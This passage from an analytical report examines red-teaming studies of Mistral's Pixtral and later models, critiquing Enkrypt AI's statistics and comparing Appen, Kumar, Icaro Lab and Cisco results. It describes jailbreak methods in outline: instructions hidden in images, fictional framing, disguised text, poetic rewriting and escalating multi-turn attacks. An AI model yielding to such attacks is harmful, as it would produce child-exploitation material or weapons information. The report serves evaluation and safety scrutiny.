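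Most of Enkrypt AI's recommendations are ordinary security advice, and the calls for testing and training match what Mistral had already promised under the 2024 child-safety principles. Other parts have little to do with the findings. The examples of what to test for include bias in consumer banking and toxic language in customer support, which suggests that Enkrypt AI reused a general checklist.

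Enkrypt AI's most specific recommendation was to train the models with one pass through its red-teaming data using direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Here, the preferred answer would presumably be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply.

Training of this kind might not have closed the gap with the rival models. Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Alignment Offering* advertises a 70% reduction in risk with no loss of performance. That figure may not apply to attack success rates, which are different from the company's risk score. But if training did cut the Pixtral models' 68% attack success rate by 70%, about 20% of the prompts would still produce harmful content, and a business would still need guardrails that could read images.

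People who download a model can leave out guardrails and monitoring, just as they can leave out Mistral's own moderation service. Retraining the Pixtral copies already in circulation is also up to whoever holds them, though a careful business could do it without waiting for Mistral.

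## What the Pixtral figures can and cannot show

The success rates that Enkrypt AI reported for the Pixtral models are much more reliable than the multiples that compare them with GPT-4o and Claude. The multiples depend on a few answers from those two models and differ between parts of the company's report.

### Inconsistencies in the report

| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
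| CSEM, 60 times as likely | Both Pixtral models | Pixtral Large alone |
| CBRN multiple | 40, for both models | 18, for Pixtral Large |
| Anthropic's model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "claude-3-sonnet" |
| OpenAI's model | GPT-4o | "gpt-4.0" |
| Subjects of the CBRN test | Chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science | Chemistry, biology and cybersecurity |

The model names are probably slips, because National Law Review's *Multimodal AI at a Crossroads*, a version of the company's announcement, has the same sentence with "claude-3.7-sonnet" in it. A real mix-up would have changed the comparison, since Claude 3 Sonnet is older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

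The mention of cybersecurity could matter more, because the 90% success rate for CBRN attacks comes from the same passage. If those attacks included questions about hacking, that rate doesn't describe the 200 CBRN prompts. But Enkrypt AI may have reused text from another test, as it seems to have done with its recommendations.

The multiples are harder to explain as slips. Enkrypt AI's press release, *Read the latest press release on the multimodal AI red teaming safety* (2025), gives a CBRN range of 18 to 40. The arithmetic mostly rules out the reading this range suggests, that one model was at each end.

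### How firm the 60 is

Enkrypt AI charts the success rate for CSEM but doesn't state it in the text. The other numbers allow an estimate, which is an inference and not a reported result. It assumes that the 68% covers all 700 prompts, and that the 90% is the average CBRN rate for the two Pixtral models:

- 68% of 700 prompts is 476 successes.
- 90% of the 200 CBRN prompts is 180 successes.
- That leaves 296 successes among the 500 CSEM prompts, or about 59%.
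- One-sixtieth of 59% is about 1%, or 5 of the 500 prompts.

The multiple of 60 probably depends on about five unsafe answers from each rival. Four unsafe answers would have made it 74, and six would have made it 49. Enkrypt AI gives a single multiple for both rivals, so either their results were nearly the same or the company averaged them.

Chance alone can change a count that small by a large proportion. The 95% confidence interval for 5 in 500 runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Dividing 59% by each end gives a multiple of roughly 25 to 180. The interval for the Pixtral rate itself is much narrower relative to the rate, at about 55% to 64%.

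Even a multiple of 25 would be a very large gap, so the figures support the claim that the Pixtral models produced CSEM far more often than competing models. They can't show whether it was 30 times as often or 100.

These intervals also assume that the prompts were independent, which they may not have been. Both examples that Enkrypt AI printed use the same jailbreak wording. If most of the 700 prompts used it too, the test mainly measured resistance to one technique. A model trained to recognize that technique would have scored well on nearly every prompt but might do much worse against another attack. Enkrypt AI's later CBRN test, by Kumar and colleagues, found large differences in how well models resisted different attacks.

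The 59% depends on how Enkrypt AI calculated the 68%. If the company averaged the CSEM and CBRN rates without weighting them by the number of prompts, the CSEM rate would be 46%, so the models would still have failed on nearly half of the prompts about child exploitation.

### Why 18 and 40 don't fit together

If the two Pixtral models averaged 90%, Pixtral Large cannot have been 18 times as likely as the rivals to give CBRN information and Pixtral 12B 40 times as likely. The average multiple would be 29, so the rivals' rate would be 3.1% (90% ÷ 29), and Pixtral 12B would have had to answer 124% of the prompts.

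Pixtral 12B could have answered at most 100% of the prompts, which would put the rivals at 2.5% and Pixtral Large at 45%. The two Pixtral models would then average 72.5%, well short of 90%.

One possible explanation is that the 90% figure describes only one of the models. Enkrypt AI writes that "the model" gave CBRN information but does not specify which model.

| What the 90% describes | Rivals' rate | Pixtral Large (18 times) | Pixtral 12B (40 times) | Possible? |
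|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both models | 3.1% | 56% | 124% | No |
| Pixtral Large alone | 5% | 90% | 200% | No |
| Pixtral 12B alone | 2.25% | 40.5% | 90% | Yes |

If the 90% applies only to Pixtral 12B, then Pixtral Large refused more than half of the CBRN prompts, a large difference between the models that the headline figure doesn't show. The CSEM estimate would also rise to about 69%, because CBRN prompts would account for fewer of the 476 successes.

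Alternatively, Enkrypt AI may have used two baselines, perhaps one for each rival. With a Pixtral rate of 90%, a multiple of 18 implies that a rival answered 10 of the 200 prompts, and a multiple of 40 implies four or five. A difference of five or six answers could therefore account for the gap between the two published multiples.

### A separate test of the same models

Researchers at Appen, which supplies training data and human raters to AI developers, ran a test that helps to check Enkrypt AI's rates. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested Pixtral 12B, and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) repeated the test on Pixtral Large. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts used an image, and each of those had a text-only equivalent.

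| Model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 61% | 63% |
| Pixtral Large | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 9% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 5% | 12% |

The Pixtral rates are close to those Enkrypt AI found, but the multiples are much smaller. Across all prompts, the Pixtral models were about three to seven times as likely as the two rivals to give a harmful answer. On the prompts with images, which are closer to Enkrypt AI's design, they were about six to twelve times as likely.

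The Appen results don't refute the figure of 60, because Appen had no prompt set devoted to CSEM or CBRN weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have focused their safety training on the most harmful subjects, which would make the gap wider there. But the results suggest that the figure of 60 doesn't reflect how the models compare in general.

The Appen figures are inconsistent. The table comes from the appendix by Ford and colleagues, but their main text gives much lower rates for the older rivals, 4% to 7% for GPT-4o and under 3% for Claude. The appendix is probably the better guide because it is closer to Van Doren and Ford's earlier published results. Using the lower rates would raise the multiples above 10, while Pixtral 12B's own rate would stay above 60%. Here too, small changes in the rivals' rates greatly change the multiple.

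The paired prompts are also relevant to Enkrypt AI's claim that the danger came from instructions hidden in images. Plain text worked slightly better than images against Pixtral 12B and clearly better against Pixtral Large. Enkrypt AI's test used different subjects and attacks, so images might still have mattered there.

### The vendor's interest and the unpublished prompts

Enkrypt AI's interest in selling remedies is most likely to have affected what it chose to test and emphasize. According to its press release, the company ran the exercise on several multimodal models, then focused its report on two from Mistral. If it chose those two because they did worst, and compared them with the rivals that did best, the multiples would exaggerate how unusual the Mistral models were.

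That kind of selection wouldn't make the Pixtral rates wrong. Inventing the rates would also have been risky, because Mistral, Amazon and anyone with the weights could test the same models. The Appen results are further evidence against the suspicion, although Appen also sells services to AI developers.

The complaint that outsiders can't see the prompts is harder to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that a set of "harmful" prompts can include permitted requests, and readers can't tell how many of Enkrypt AI's "edge-case" CSEM scenarios a good model might reasonably have answered.

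Enkrypt AI has a good defence for withholding its prompts, because publishing them would give working attacks to people who want this material. It would also let developers train their models on the test. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, withholds prompts for the second reason. Its safety benchmark uses two parallel sets of prompts, one for developers to practise on and one that MLCommons holds back (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*).

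MLCommons publishes its definitions of each hazard, so outsiders can at least judge what it counts as a failure. Without releasing anything dangerous, Enkrypt AI could have reported how many unsafe answers each of the four models gave in each category, which would have settled most of the inconsistencies. It could also have let a child-protection group or a government laboratory inspect a sample of the prompts and answers.

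### Graders and their errors

Enkrypt AI reported that people reviewed the answers, but not how often the reviewers agreed or whether they knew which model had written each answer. A reviewer who expects Pixtral to fail might judge a doubtful answer more harshly when it comes from Pixtral. In the Appen test, the raters didn't know which model they were judging, and Van Doren and Ford reported agreement of about 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

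Grading errors would probably do little damage to the Pixtral rates. For an idea of how large such errors can be, MLCommons gives the error rates of the automated grader in its jailbreak benchmark: it passes 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and flags 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. If Enkrypt AI's reviewers had been that unreliable, and x is the true CSEM rate for the Pixtral models, then

0.829x + 0.297(1 − x) = 0.592

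and x comes to about 55%. Even a fairly poor grader would have moved the result by only four points, because the two kinds of error largely cancel out when about half of the answers are unsafe.

Grading errors don't cancel out when almost every answer is safe. The same grader would have reported a rate of about 30% for a rival that never gave an unsafe answer, so Enkrypt AI's reviewers must have raised far fewer false alarms than that. But false alarms on 1% of a rival's safe answers would account for all five of its apparent failures. Its true failure rate could then be zero, which would make the multiple meaningless. If the reviewers had instead missed five real failures, the multiple would be about 30.

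Appen's raters also agreed less about Claude's answers than about the other models'. Van Doren and Ford attribute this to Claude's frequent refusals rather than real disagreement about harm. Whatever the cause, Enkrypt AI's multiples depend most on reliable grading of the models that rarely fail.

### Filters on different access routes

Amazon hosted Pixtral Large and Mistral hosted Pixtral 12B. They and the hosts of the rival models may have applied different filters. Ford and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own test, so they don't attribute the differences they found to how the developers trained the models.

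Filters can noticeably change a Mistral model's score. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades models on plain harmful questions in English, without jailbreaks. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large earned "Fair" through the API and "Good" when MLCommons added a filter on its answers. GPT-4o also earned "Good", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned "Very Good". By the benchmark's definitions, the unfiltered Mistral model gave more than 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a reference system, and Claude gave fewer than half as many. The Mistral model therefore gave at least three times as many unsafe answers as Claude, on easier prompts than Enkrypt AI's.

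However, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 1.0 En Us Official Default* gives the first Mistral Large, from February 2024, an overall grade of "Very Good" without stating whether the model had a filter. If it had no filter, the older model handled plain harmful questions better than its successor did.

Enkrypt AI's comparison can't show that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models better, because the filters might have caused part of the difference. It is still useful to a business choosing a hosted model, because the business gets the filters too. In its French results, MLCommons advises readers to "consider the grade for the configuration you employ".

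The comparison may understate Pixtral's risk of misuse, because any filters that Amazon or Mistral applied would have made the models look safer than the downloaded copies.

The comparison between the two Pixtral models is weaker, because any real difference in how they responded to CBRN prompts could have come from the models or from the services hosting them.

### Accuracy and uplift

Enkrypt AI described many of the CBRN answers as "highly detailed", but it didn't report testing whether they were accurate or how much they would add to an attacker's capabilities. Its 90% figure therefore measures how often Pixtral answered, not how dangerous the answers were.

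Amazon's uplift study shows that a model can give technical instruction without giving material uplift. Gupta and colleagues used a search for scientific and instructional keywords to check how often their model had given technical instruction to the people writing attack plans. It had done so for at least 96% of the plans in each of the four CBRN domains, but it gave material uplift in only one. The 96% figure alone would not have been enough to identify that domain.

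Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model. The two groups' plans didn't differ significantly in viability. The study used models from the summer of 2023, so it is poor evidence about newer ones.

The best defense of Enkrypt AI's approach is that testing for refusals is useful because nobody knows how much a model can help. Amazon needed hundreds of participants and dozens of experts to measure uplift for one model. A refusal test takes little enough work to run on every release, and if a model does badly, the public is relying on its answers being too poor to use. The Pixtral models' answers may well have been that poor in 2025. Enkrypt AI's findings show that the models would seldom have refused someone trying to build a weapon, but they give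 no reason to think that the models could have helped that person succeed.

Uplift matters much less for CSEM. A weapon recipe harms nobody until someone follows it successfully, whereas sexual text about a child is already prohibited material when the model writes it. The text doesn't have to be accurate to be abusive, and it is no less abusive because similar text exists elsewhere. MLCommons's definitions reflect this difference. An answer about weapons fails if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" making them, while one about child sexual exploitation also fails if it merely contains or describes the abuse.

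This applies most clearly to the two CSEM categories that asked for sexual or abusive text, where the text produced by a successful attack could itself be the harm. Grooming is closer to the weapons case, because advice on manipulating a child does harm when someone uses it, and it is unclear how much it adds to what an abuser already knows. Blackmail falls in between, because a threatening message is ready to send as soon as the model has written it. Enkrypt AI's text gives no separate rates for these categories. Because the grading criteria were broad, the estimated 59% is an upper limit on how often the models wrote exploitation material, and the true share could be much lower.

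## How Mistral, Thorn and Amazon answered, May 2025 to 2026

Mistral responded to Enkrypt AI's test with a short statement about child safety and a promise to study the results. It doesn't appear to have published a review, a fix for the two Pixtral models or a retest. The fullest account of Mistral's own child-safety testing is in a progress report that Thorn, the nonprofit behind the 2024 child-safety principles, published later in 2025.

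### The first statements

A Mistral spokesperson told Euronews that the company "has a zero tolerance policy on child safety". The spokesperson called red teaming for CSAM essential, said Mistral was "partnering with Thorn on the topic", and promised to examine Enkrypt AI's report in detail. But Thorn told Euronews that it was not then working with Mistral on any red teaming, though the two were in discussions.

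Mistral may have been referring to the principles it adopted in 2024, which include a commitment to stress testing. But Thorn wasn't helping to test Mistral's models, although most readers would take the statement to mean that it was.

The quoted statement didn't address CBRN weapons, although Enkrypt AI had reported a 90% success rate in its CBRN tests. JikGuard's *Multimodal AI poses new safety risks, creates CSEM and weapons info* (2025), apparently a repost of another outlet's article, puts the CBRN results first and quotes the same three sentences from Mistral. The identical quotations suggest that Mistral provided nothing else, although journalists often quote only part of a statement.

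Mistral also didn't dispute any of the figures, describe its own tests of the two models, or advise customers who were using them. On child safety, the spokesperson mentioned only CSAM. Mistral's definition of CSAM doesn't cover text, which is all the Pixtral models produce, but the spokesperson was probably using the better-known term loosely.

### Amazon's position as host

Amazon had hosted Pixtral Large for only a month when Enkrypt AI published its findings. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced the service on April 8 in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Pixtral Large 25.02* (2025) and was the first cloud provider to offer that version as a fully managed service.

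ITEdgeNews' *Enkrypt AI releases major safety report exposing novel multimodal attack* only paraphrases Amazon's reply to the findings, saying that AWS "emphasizes collaboration on safety measures to protect users". It names no spokesperson or specific measure. The surrounding text reads like a pitch to journalists on Enkrypt AI's behalf, so the article is weak evidence even of what Amazon said.

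In its CSAM transparency report for 2025, Amazon says AWS prohibits customers from using its AI services to harm or abuse minors, including through grooming. In its own consumer products, such as the shopping assistant Rufus, Amazon also blocks exploitative prompts and answers. The AWS policy gives Amazon grounds to act against a customer who misuses Pixtral Large, but it doesn't affect how the model answers.

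The developer of a hosted model may also know little about how people misuse it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that when Amazon retains prompts and answers from certain models to look for abuse, it doesn't share them with the outside company that made the model. If Amazon treats Mistral's models the same way, Mistral would depend on Amazon or its customers to report problems.

### Thorn's progress report on Mistral

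*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) describes how companies carried out the child-safety principles between April 2024 and April 2025. That period ended just before Enkrypt AI published its test, so the report is more useful for understanding how Mistral handled the Pixtral models than how it reacted to the test. Thorn collected Mistral's answers through a survey and did not audit them.

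Mistral also agreed to an optional step in which Thorn compared the company's answers with its commitments and listed the gaps. Portnoff and Simpson give no such lists for OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic, so the gaps in Mistral's record are not evidence that it did worse than those companies.

| Area | What Mistral reported doing | What it had not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Automated CSEM tests and internal red teaming | Comprehensive red teaming by outsiders |
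| Models already on its servers | Tracking live performance | Assessing any it had not tested before |
| Prompts sent to its servers | Flagging text and images that break its policy | No gap listed |
| Answers from its servers | Taking reports from users | Detecting CSEM or AI-generated CSAM |
| Open-weight models | Taking reports from users | Preventing or deterring abusive requests |
| Customers' own fine-tuning | No measure described | Stopping customers from training models to produce CSEM |
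| Model cards | Waiting for details of the EU AI Act | Adding a child-safety section |

Mistral told Thorn that it had assessed 100% of newly hosted models for their ability to produce CSEM before making them available. Mistral released both Pixtral models after committing to the principles in April 2024, so the figure should include them. Yet Enkrypt AI's results imply that the two models failed on roughly 59% of its CSEM prompts.

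Both figures can be correct, because Mistral's 100% is the share of models it tested, not the share that did well. Mistral's automated tests may have missed the weakness, perhaps because they didn't use Enkrypt AI's jailbreak. Or Mistral may have found it and relied on protections outside the model. Mistral told Thorn that it dealt with known vulnerabilities before release, either by retraining the model or at another layer of its safety systems. But a filter on Mistral's servers would not have protected people who used Pixtral Large through Amazon.

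Google told Thorn that it wrote more than 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024. Mistral gave no comparable numbers. Portnoff and Simpson still found no gap between Mistral's stress testing and its commitment, which doesn't specify a number of prompts or require outside testers.

The lack of detection in the answers from Mistral's models is the gap most relevant to Enkrypt AI's test. Even a text-only filter, such as the one Mistral already offered customers, could have checked Pixtral's answers. Thorn's finding also means Mistral had carried out only half of its 2024 commitment to detect abusive content in both prompts and answers.

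Mistral told Thorn that it used in-house classifiers to flag text and image inputs, but declined to disclose how well they worked. It had previously used Thorn's Safer service but had stopped. Safer compares uploaded images with known CSAM, so it probably wouldn't have blocked Enkrypt AI's attack, which used images to carry instructions.

Mistral reported detecting no CSAM in uploads, receiving no user reports about child exploitation, and sending no CSAM reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic reported 859 instances of CSAM in uploads over roughly the same period. Mistral may have detected none because few people uploaded such material or because its classifiers missed it. Mistral had no count of CSEM prompts, the category Enkrypt AI tested, because it was still auditing its text content.

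Mistral relied on users to report problems with its open-weight models. This can help when a model gives a harmful answer to someone who didn't want one, but a person who asks for CSEM on a private computer is unlikely to report getting it. Mistral also took the precaution of releasing a model to 5% of users before everyone else, but this works only on Mistral's own servers. Portnoff and Simpson suggest training open models to respond to abusive requests with prevention messages. That protection would be part of the weights, so it would reach people who download the model, although they could remove it with further training.

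Mistral repeatedly told Thorn that it was waiting for final details of the EU AI Act before settling its red-teaming process and adding child-safety sections to its model cards. Although it is reasonable for a company to avoid designing the same process twice, Mistral had made these promises independently of the Act. Anthropic reported adding a child-safety section to its model cards during the same period.

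### What happened to the Pixtral models

Mistral doesn't appear to have released a corrected version of either Pixtral model. It deprecated Pixtral Large in February 2026, nine months after Enkrypt AI's report and 15 months after the model's release.

Amazon planned to keep Pixtral Large for longer. Its documentation lists the model as active, with an end-of-life date no earlier than April 8, 2026, exactly a year after Amazon began hosting it. AWS promises in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* to keep every hosted model for at least 12 months, so the date looks like the standard minimum rather than a reaction to the test. Because it is only the earliest possible date, it doesn't establish when Amazon stopped offering the model.

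Mistral's decision to deprecate Pixtral Large was probably routine too. The company has since built image input into its general-purpose flagship, Mistral Large 4, which it describes as "natively multimodal". There is less need for a separate line of vision-language models once the main models accept images. A business that moves from Pixtral to a newer model would still have to test whether the newer one refuses more reliably.

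### Shieldstral

On August 4, 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a safety classifier with three billion parameters that judges text, images or both. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents it as a general moderation tool and links the release to Mistral's membership of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes the chipmaker Nvidia. Mistral didn't describe Shieldstral as a response to Enkrypt AI's findings.

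Many older filters have a fixed list of harmful categories, and changing the list means retraining the filter. Shieldstral instead lets an operator write each rule as a yes-or-no question. A request to the classifier has three parts:

- an instruction, which explains the setting and how strict to be, and can define unsafe content
- a question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?"
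- the content to judge, which can be a prompt, an answer, both together, or an image with or without text

Shieldstral does not write an explanation. It calculates one raw score for "yes" and another for "no", then converts them into a number between 0 and 1. If the raw scores are a and b, the result is

score = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

For example, raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a result of 0.88. An operator who blocks content above 0.5 would block this content, but one who blocks only above 0.9 would allow it. Mistral describes the scores as calibrated, which means that about 88% of content scoring 0.88 should break the rule.

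The same method can check whether a model refused a request. This could help with a problem Vidgen and colleagues found in 2023, when Mistral's first moderation prompt wrongly flagged many safe answers, including refusals. An operator can now check separately whether the user's request was harmful and whether the model complied.

Mistral trained Shieldstral on public safety datasets that it converted to this format, along with artificial examples. It made these by having a language model rewrite safe text to break one rule but not a very similar one. This was meant to teach the classifier to apply the rule it was given, including rules it had never seen, instead of memorizing a list. Image examples were harder to create because a language model can't produce unsafe images the way it produces text. Mistral supplemented the few image moderation datasets available with ordinary images as examples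 of safe content.

Mistral reports that in moderating text, Shieldstral matches or beats other open safety filters up to seven times its size, and that it sets a new record for moderating images. Mistral kept the test examples out of the training data. These comparisons are useful for choosing between open filters, but they don't give the share of harmful content that Shieldstral misses. A filter could outperform its competitors and still miss many harmful requests hidden in images, especially if the test images were mostly ordinary photographs.

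Shieldstral could in principle have helped against Enkrypt AI's attack because it can read an image together with its text, which Mistral's moderation service couldn't do in 2025, and can check the model's answer before the user sees it. How well it would work depends partly on the questions the operator gives it. If the operator asks only about violence, Shieldstral could let through grooming advice that contains none.

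Shieldstral is fairly cheap to run. It fits on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Mistral released it under the Apache 2.0 license. A business that runs its own copy of a Mistral model could reasonably add it.

But Shieldstral doesn't change the model it screens. Suppose Shieldstral catches 90% of unsafe answers, and Pixtral gives such answers to 59% of CSEM prompts. A service that installs the filter would still return unsafe answers to about 6% of those prompts. On a private computer without the filter, the rate would still be 59%.

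## Tests of later Mistral models, June 2025 to 2026

A filter such as Shieldstral matters less if the model it is used with already refuses dangerous requests. Since June 2025, two security companies, a data company and a research group in Rome have published tests of how well other Mistral models refuse them. In the two comparisons that used plain harmful requests, Mistral's models failed more often than any rival tested. When testers used jailbreaks, models from several other developers did about as badly as Mistral's, and some did worse.

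### Enkrypt AI's CBRN study

Kumar and colleagues ran their CBRN study in the second quarter of 2025, around the time Enkrypt AI published its Pixtral report, and presented the results later that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They tested ten models: four from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic and Meta, one from Cohere, and Mistral Small.

The researchers produced the study's 200 CBRN prompts with Enkrypt AI's own method for generating red-teaming data. They divided the prompts equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and equally among requests for knowledge, instructions, new ideas and guidance on synthesis. Another 180 prompts came from the public benchmark *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built it to test safeguards against threats to national security.

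Each model received every prompt in three forms: as written, with the text disguised, and inside a fictional scenario. The two raters agreed closely, with a score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The results below are for the 200 CBRN prompts.

| Model | Requests as written | Fictional scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 89% | Up to 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 86% |
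| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | Up to 28% |
| Median of the ten models | 33.8% | 86.0% |

Kumar and colleagues give only ranges for Mistral Small (89% to 96%) and Claude Opus 4 (2% to 28%). In the table, the lowest rate in each range is assumed to be for the requests as written, which fits the 87-point gap they report between the two models.

The fictional scenario tripled GPT-4.1's rate and multiplied Llama 4 Maverick's by five. It could add at most seven points to Mistral Small's, because a jailbreak only helps with requests that a model would otherwise refuse, and Mistral Small refused about 22 of the 200. The study is therefore better evidence that Mistral Small rarely refused requests than that it was easy to jailbreak. Training it to recognize fictional scenarios would have helped little while it still answered the same requests when asked directly.

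Because of this flat profile, Mistral Small's gap with other models depends on the attack used. It did 72 points worse than Llama 4 Maverick on the requests as written, but only about ten points worse under the fictional scenario. A tester who used only the fictional scenario, the strongest attack, would have concluded that Mistral Small was fairly ordinary.

Mistral Small answered nearly nine in ten CBRN requests that contained no image. This result also weakens Enkrypt AI's claim that the danger in the Pixtral models came from instructions hidden in images.

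The gap between Mistral Small and Claude Opus 4 is too large to be due to chance. With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 93% for Mistral Small and 1% to 5% for Claude Opus 4. A bigger uncertainty is how plain the "direct" requests were. Kumar and colleagues describe their prompts as adversarial even before any disguise, so some may have included a cover story. Mistral Small might have refused more of the requests if they had been blunt questions, although Claude Opus 4 refused nearly all of the same prompts.

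### Problems with the study's figures

Kumar and colleagues report 1,140 answers per model, which equals (200 + 180) × 3. But they also report results for the 180 harmless versions of the FORTRESS prompts that Scale AI wrote to catch models that refuse too much. Including those would have brought the total to 1,680, so either the stated total leaves them out or they come from a separate run. It is also unclear what would count as a successful attack on a harmless prompt, since the user should get a helpful answer.

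Expert red-teamers had already written the harmful FORTRESS prompts to get past refusals, so sending them "directly" does not test plain requests. This probably explains why the median rate was 60.3% for these prompts as written, compared with 33.8% for Enkrypt AI's own. Disguising the text raised the rate only slightly, to 63.5%. Scale AI also labels 65 of the 180 prompts as concerning explosives, which the usual definition of CBRN excludes.

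Enkrypt AI's *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*, a web page promoting the research, gives different headline results.

| Result | Paper | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, all models | 33.8% | 38.2% |
| Strongest attack, all models | 86.0% | 81.7% |
| Highest rate for one model asked directly | 89% | 83% |
| Most resistant model overall | 13% | 18.9% |
| Least resistant model overall | 94% | 84.3% |

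The web page may describe an earlier version of the data. Its figures may also include some FORTRESS prompts, which would raise the average for direct requests and lower it for the strongest attack. Even by the web page's figures, the best and worst models were 65 points apart, so the main finding holds whichever version is right.

The paper also has smaller errors. Its overall success rate, 57.1%, is exactly the average of the three rates it calls medians, so those may be means. Its reference list credits FORTRESS to the wrong people. These mistakes suggest haste, and small differences in the study's results deserve little weight.

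The researchers accessed Mistral's model under the name "mistral-small-latest", without a version number. Given the dates, it was probably Mistral Small 3.1 or its successor, 3.2. They recorded a dated version for most of the other models.

The raters counted an answer as unsafe if it gave harmful information without hesitation, gave it with a warning, or only repeated harmful material from the prompt, which gives an attacker nothing new. Kumar and colleagues write that models such as Mistral's tended to give harmful information without hesitation, so repetition probably didn't inflate Mistral Small's rate much. As with the Pixtral test, they didn't measure whether the answers were correct or gave any uplift.

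Kumar and colleagues say they shared their findings with the affected developers before publication, so Mistral should have known about the result by October 2025. The tests took place too close to the Pixtral report to show whether Mistral improved its models in response.

### Two jailbreak tests from Rome

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison of plain requests with jailbreaks. The team, from Icaro Lab and Sapienza University of Rome, tested 25 models from nine developers, including three Mistral models. They used 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons, spread evenly over 12 subjects, then had a language model rewrite each one in a different literary style.

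Three other language models graded the answers by majority vote. Five people labelled a sample of 600 answers to check the grading, and the researchers report strong agreement.

| Model | Plain prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium | 22.9% | 77.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0% | 65.5% |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 20.8% | 69.4% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
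| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| Average of all 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% |

On plain prompts, the three Mistral models had the three highest rates of unsafe answers, averaging 21.9% compared with about 6% for the other 22 models. They gave about a third of the unsafe answers to these prompts.

Rewriting the prompts removed most of that difference. Mistral's average rose to 70.7%, slightly below DeepSeek's 72.0% and not far above Google's 65.8%. DeepSeek V3.1 had refused most of the plain prompts and Mistral's models had refused fewer, but DeepSeek's refusals evidently depended on the wording.

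Bisconti and colleagues found the same pattern as Kumar and colleagues. Their new jailbreak would have looked more impressive if Mistral's rate had been low on plain prompts and high after rewriting, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the high rate on plain prompts.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of plain prompts, tied for the lowest rate in the test. Like Falcon's performance in 2023, this result shows that models with open weights can refuse reliably. The model's role as one of the three graders complicates the comparison, but it couldn't decide a result alone.

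The researchers also wrote 20 prompts by hand in the same style. Magistral Medium failed on 19, Mistral Large 2.1 on 17 and Mistral Small 3.2 on 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on all 20, while GPT-5 failed on two. A set of 20 prompts is enough to distinguish GPT-5 from the others, but too small to reliably rank Mistral's models against Google's or DeepSeek's.

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up from Icaro Lab, tested another jailbreak on 26 models. Mistral Large 2.1 gave unsafe answers 89% of the time, Magistral Medium 83% and Mistral Small 3.2 82%. Mistral's average of 85.0% was the fourth highest of nine developers, behind Alibaba and Meta (both 91.2%) and Google (86.7%). Anthropic had the lowest average, 47.5%.

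The follow-up did not include plain versions of its requests for comparison. Its rates are probably also higher than the jailbreak would usually achieve, because the researchers wrote 40 prompts but label several results as covering only the ten that worked best.

### Cisco's tests

Cisco, best known for networking equipment, also sells AI Defense, which tests and protects AI systems. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) used it to test eight open-weight models. Like Enkrypt AI, Cisco has something to gain from finding unsafe models, and its report recommends that businesses buy additional protection.

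In the first part of the test, each model received 1,024 single prompts from a private collection of jailbreaks and similar attacks. In the second, an attacking model held conversations with each model, usually lasting five to ten turns, and adapted its approach to the answers. It might start with innocent questions and gradually ask for more. These conversations are closer than single prompts to how a persistent person would behave.

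Mistral Large 2 had the highest rate in both parts, at 22.0% for single prompts and 92.8% for conversations. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B were close behind in conversations, at 87.0% and 86.2%. Microsoft's Phi-4 reached 54.2% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 39.7%. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the lowest rate, 25.9%, but it is a very small model and may have had trouble following a long conversation.

Mistral Large 2 did six points worse than Llama, a gap that is unlikely to be chance if Cisco held 499 conversations with each model. The 499 is more likely to be the number per model because Chang and colleagues write that they used 96 harmful goals and five strategies for each, which makes 480 combinations. However, they give 499 as the total "across all models", which would be about 62 each, and with so few the gap could easily be chance.

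The grading is a more serious weakness. Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to carry out the attacks and judge whether they succeeded. Wan and colleagues found that graders can disagree substantially about the same answers, and Cisco warns of false positives and false negatives. A weak grader is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Mistral Large 2 and gpt-oss-20b, but the exact rates deserve little confidence.

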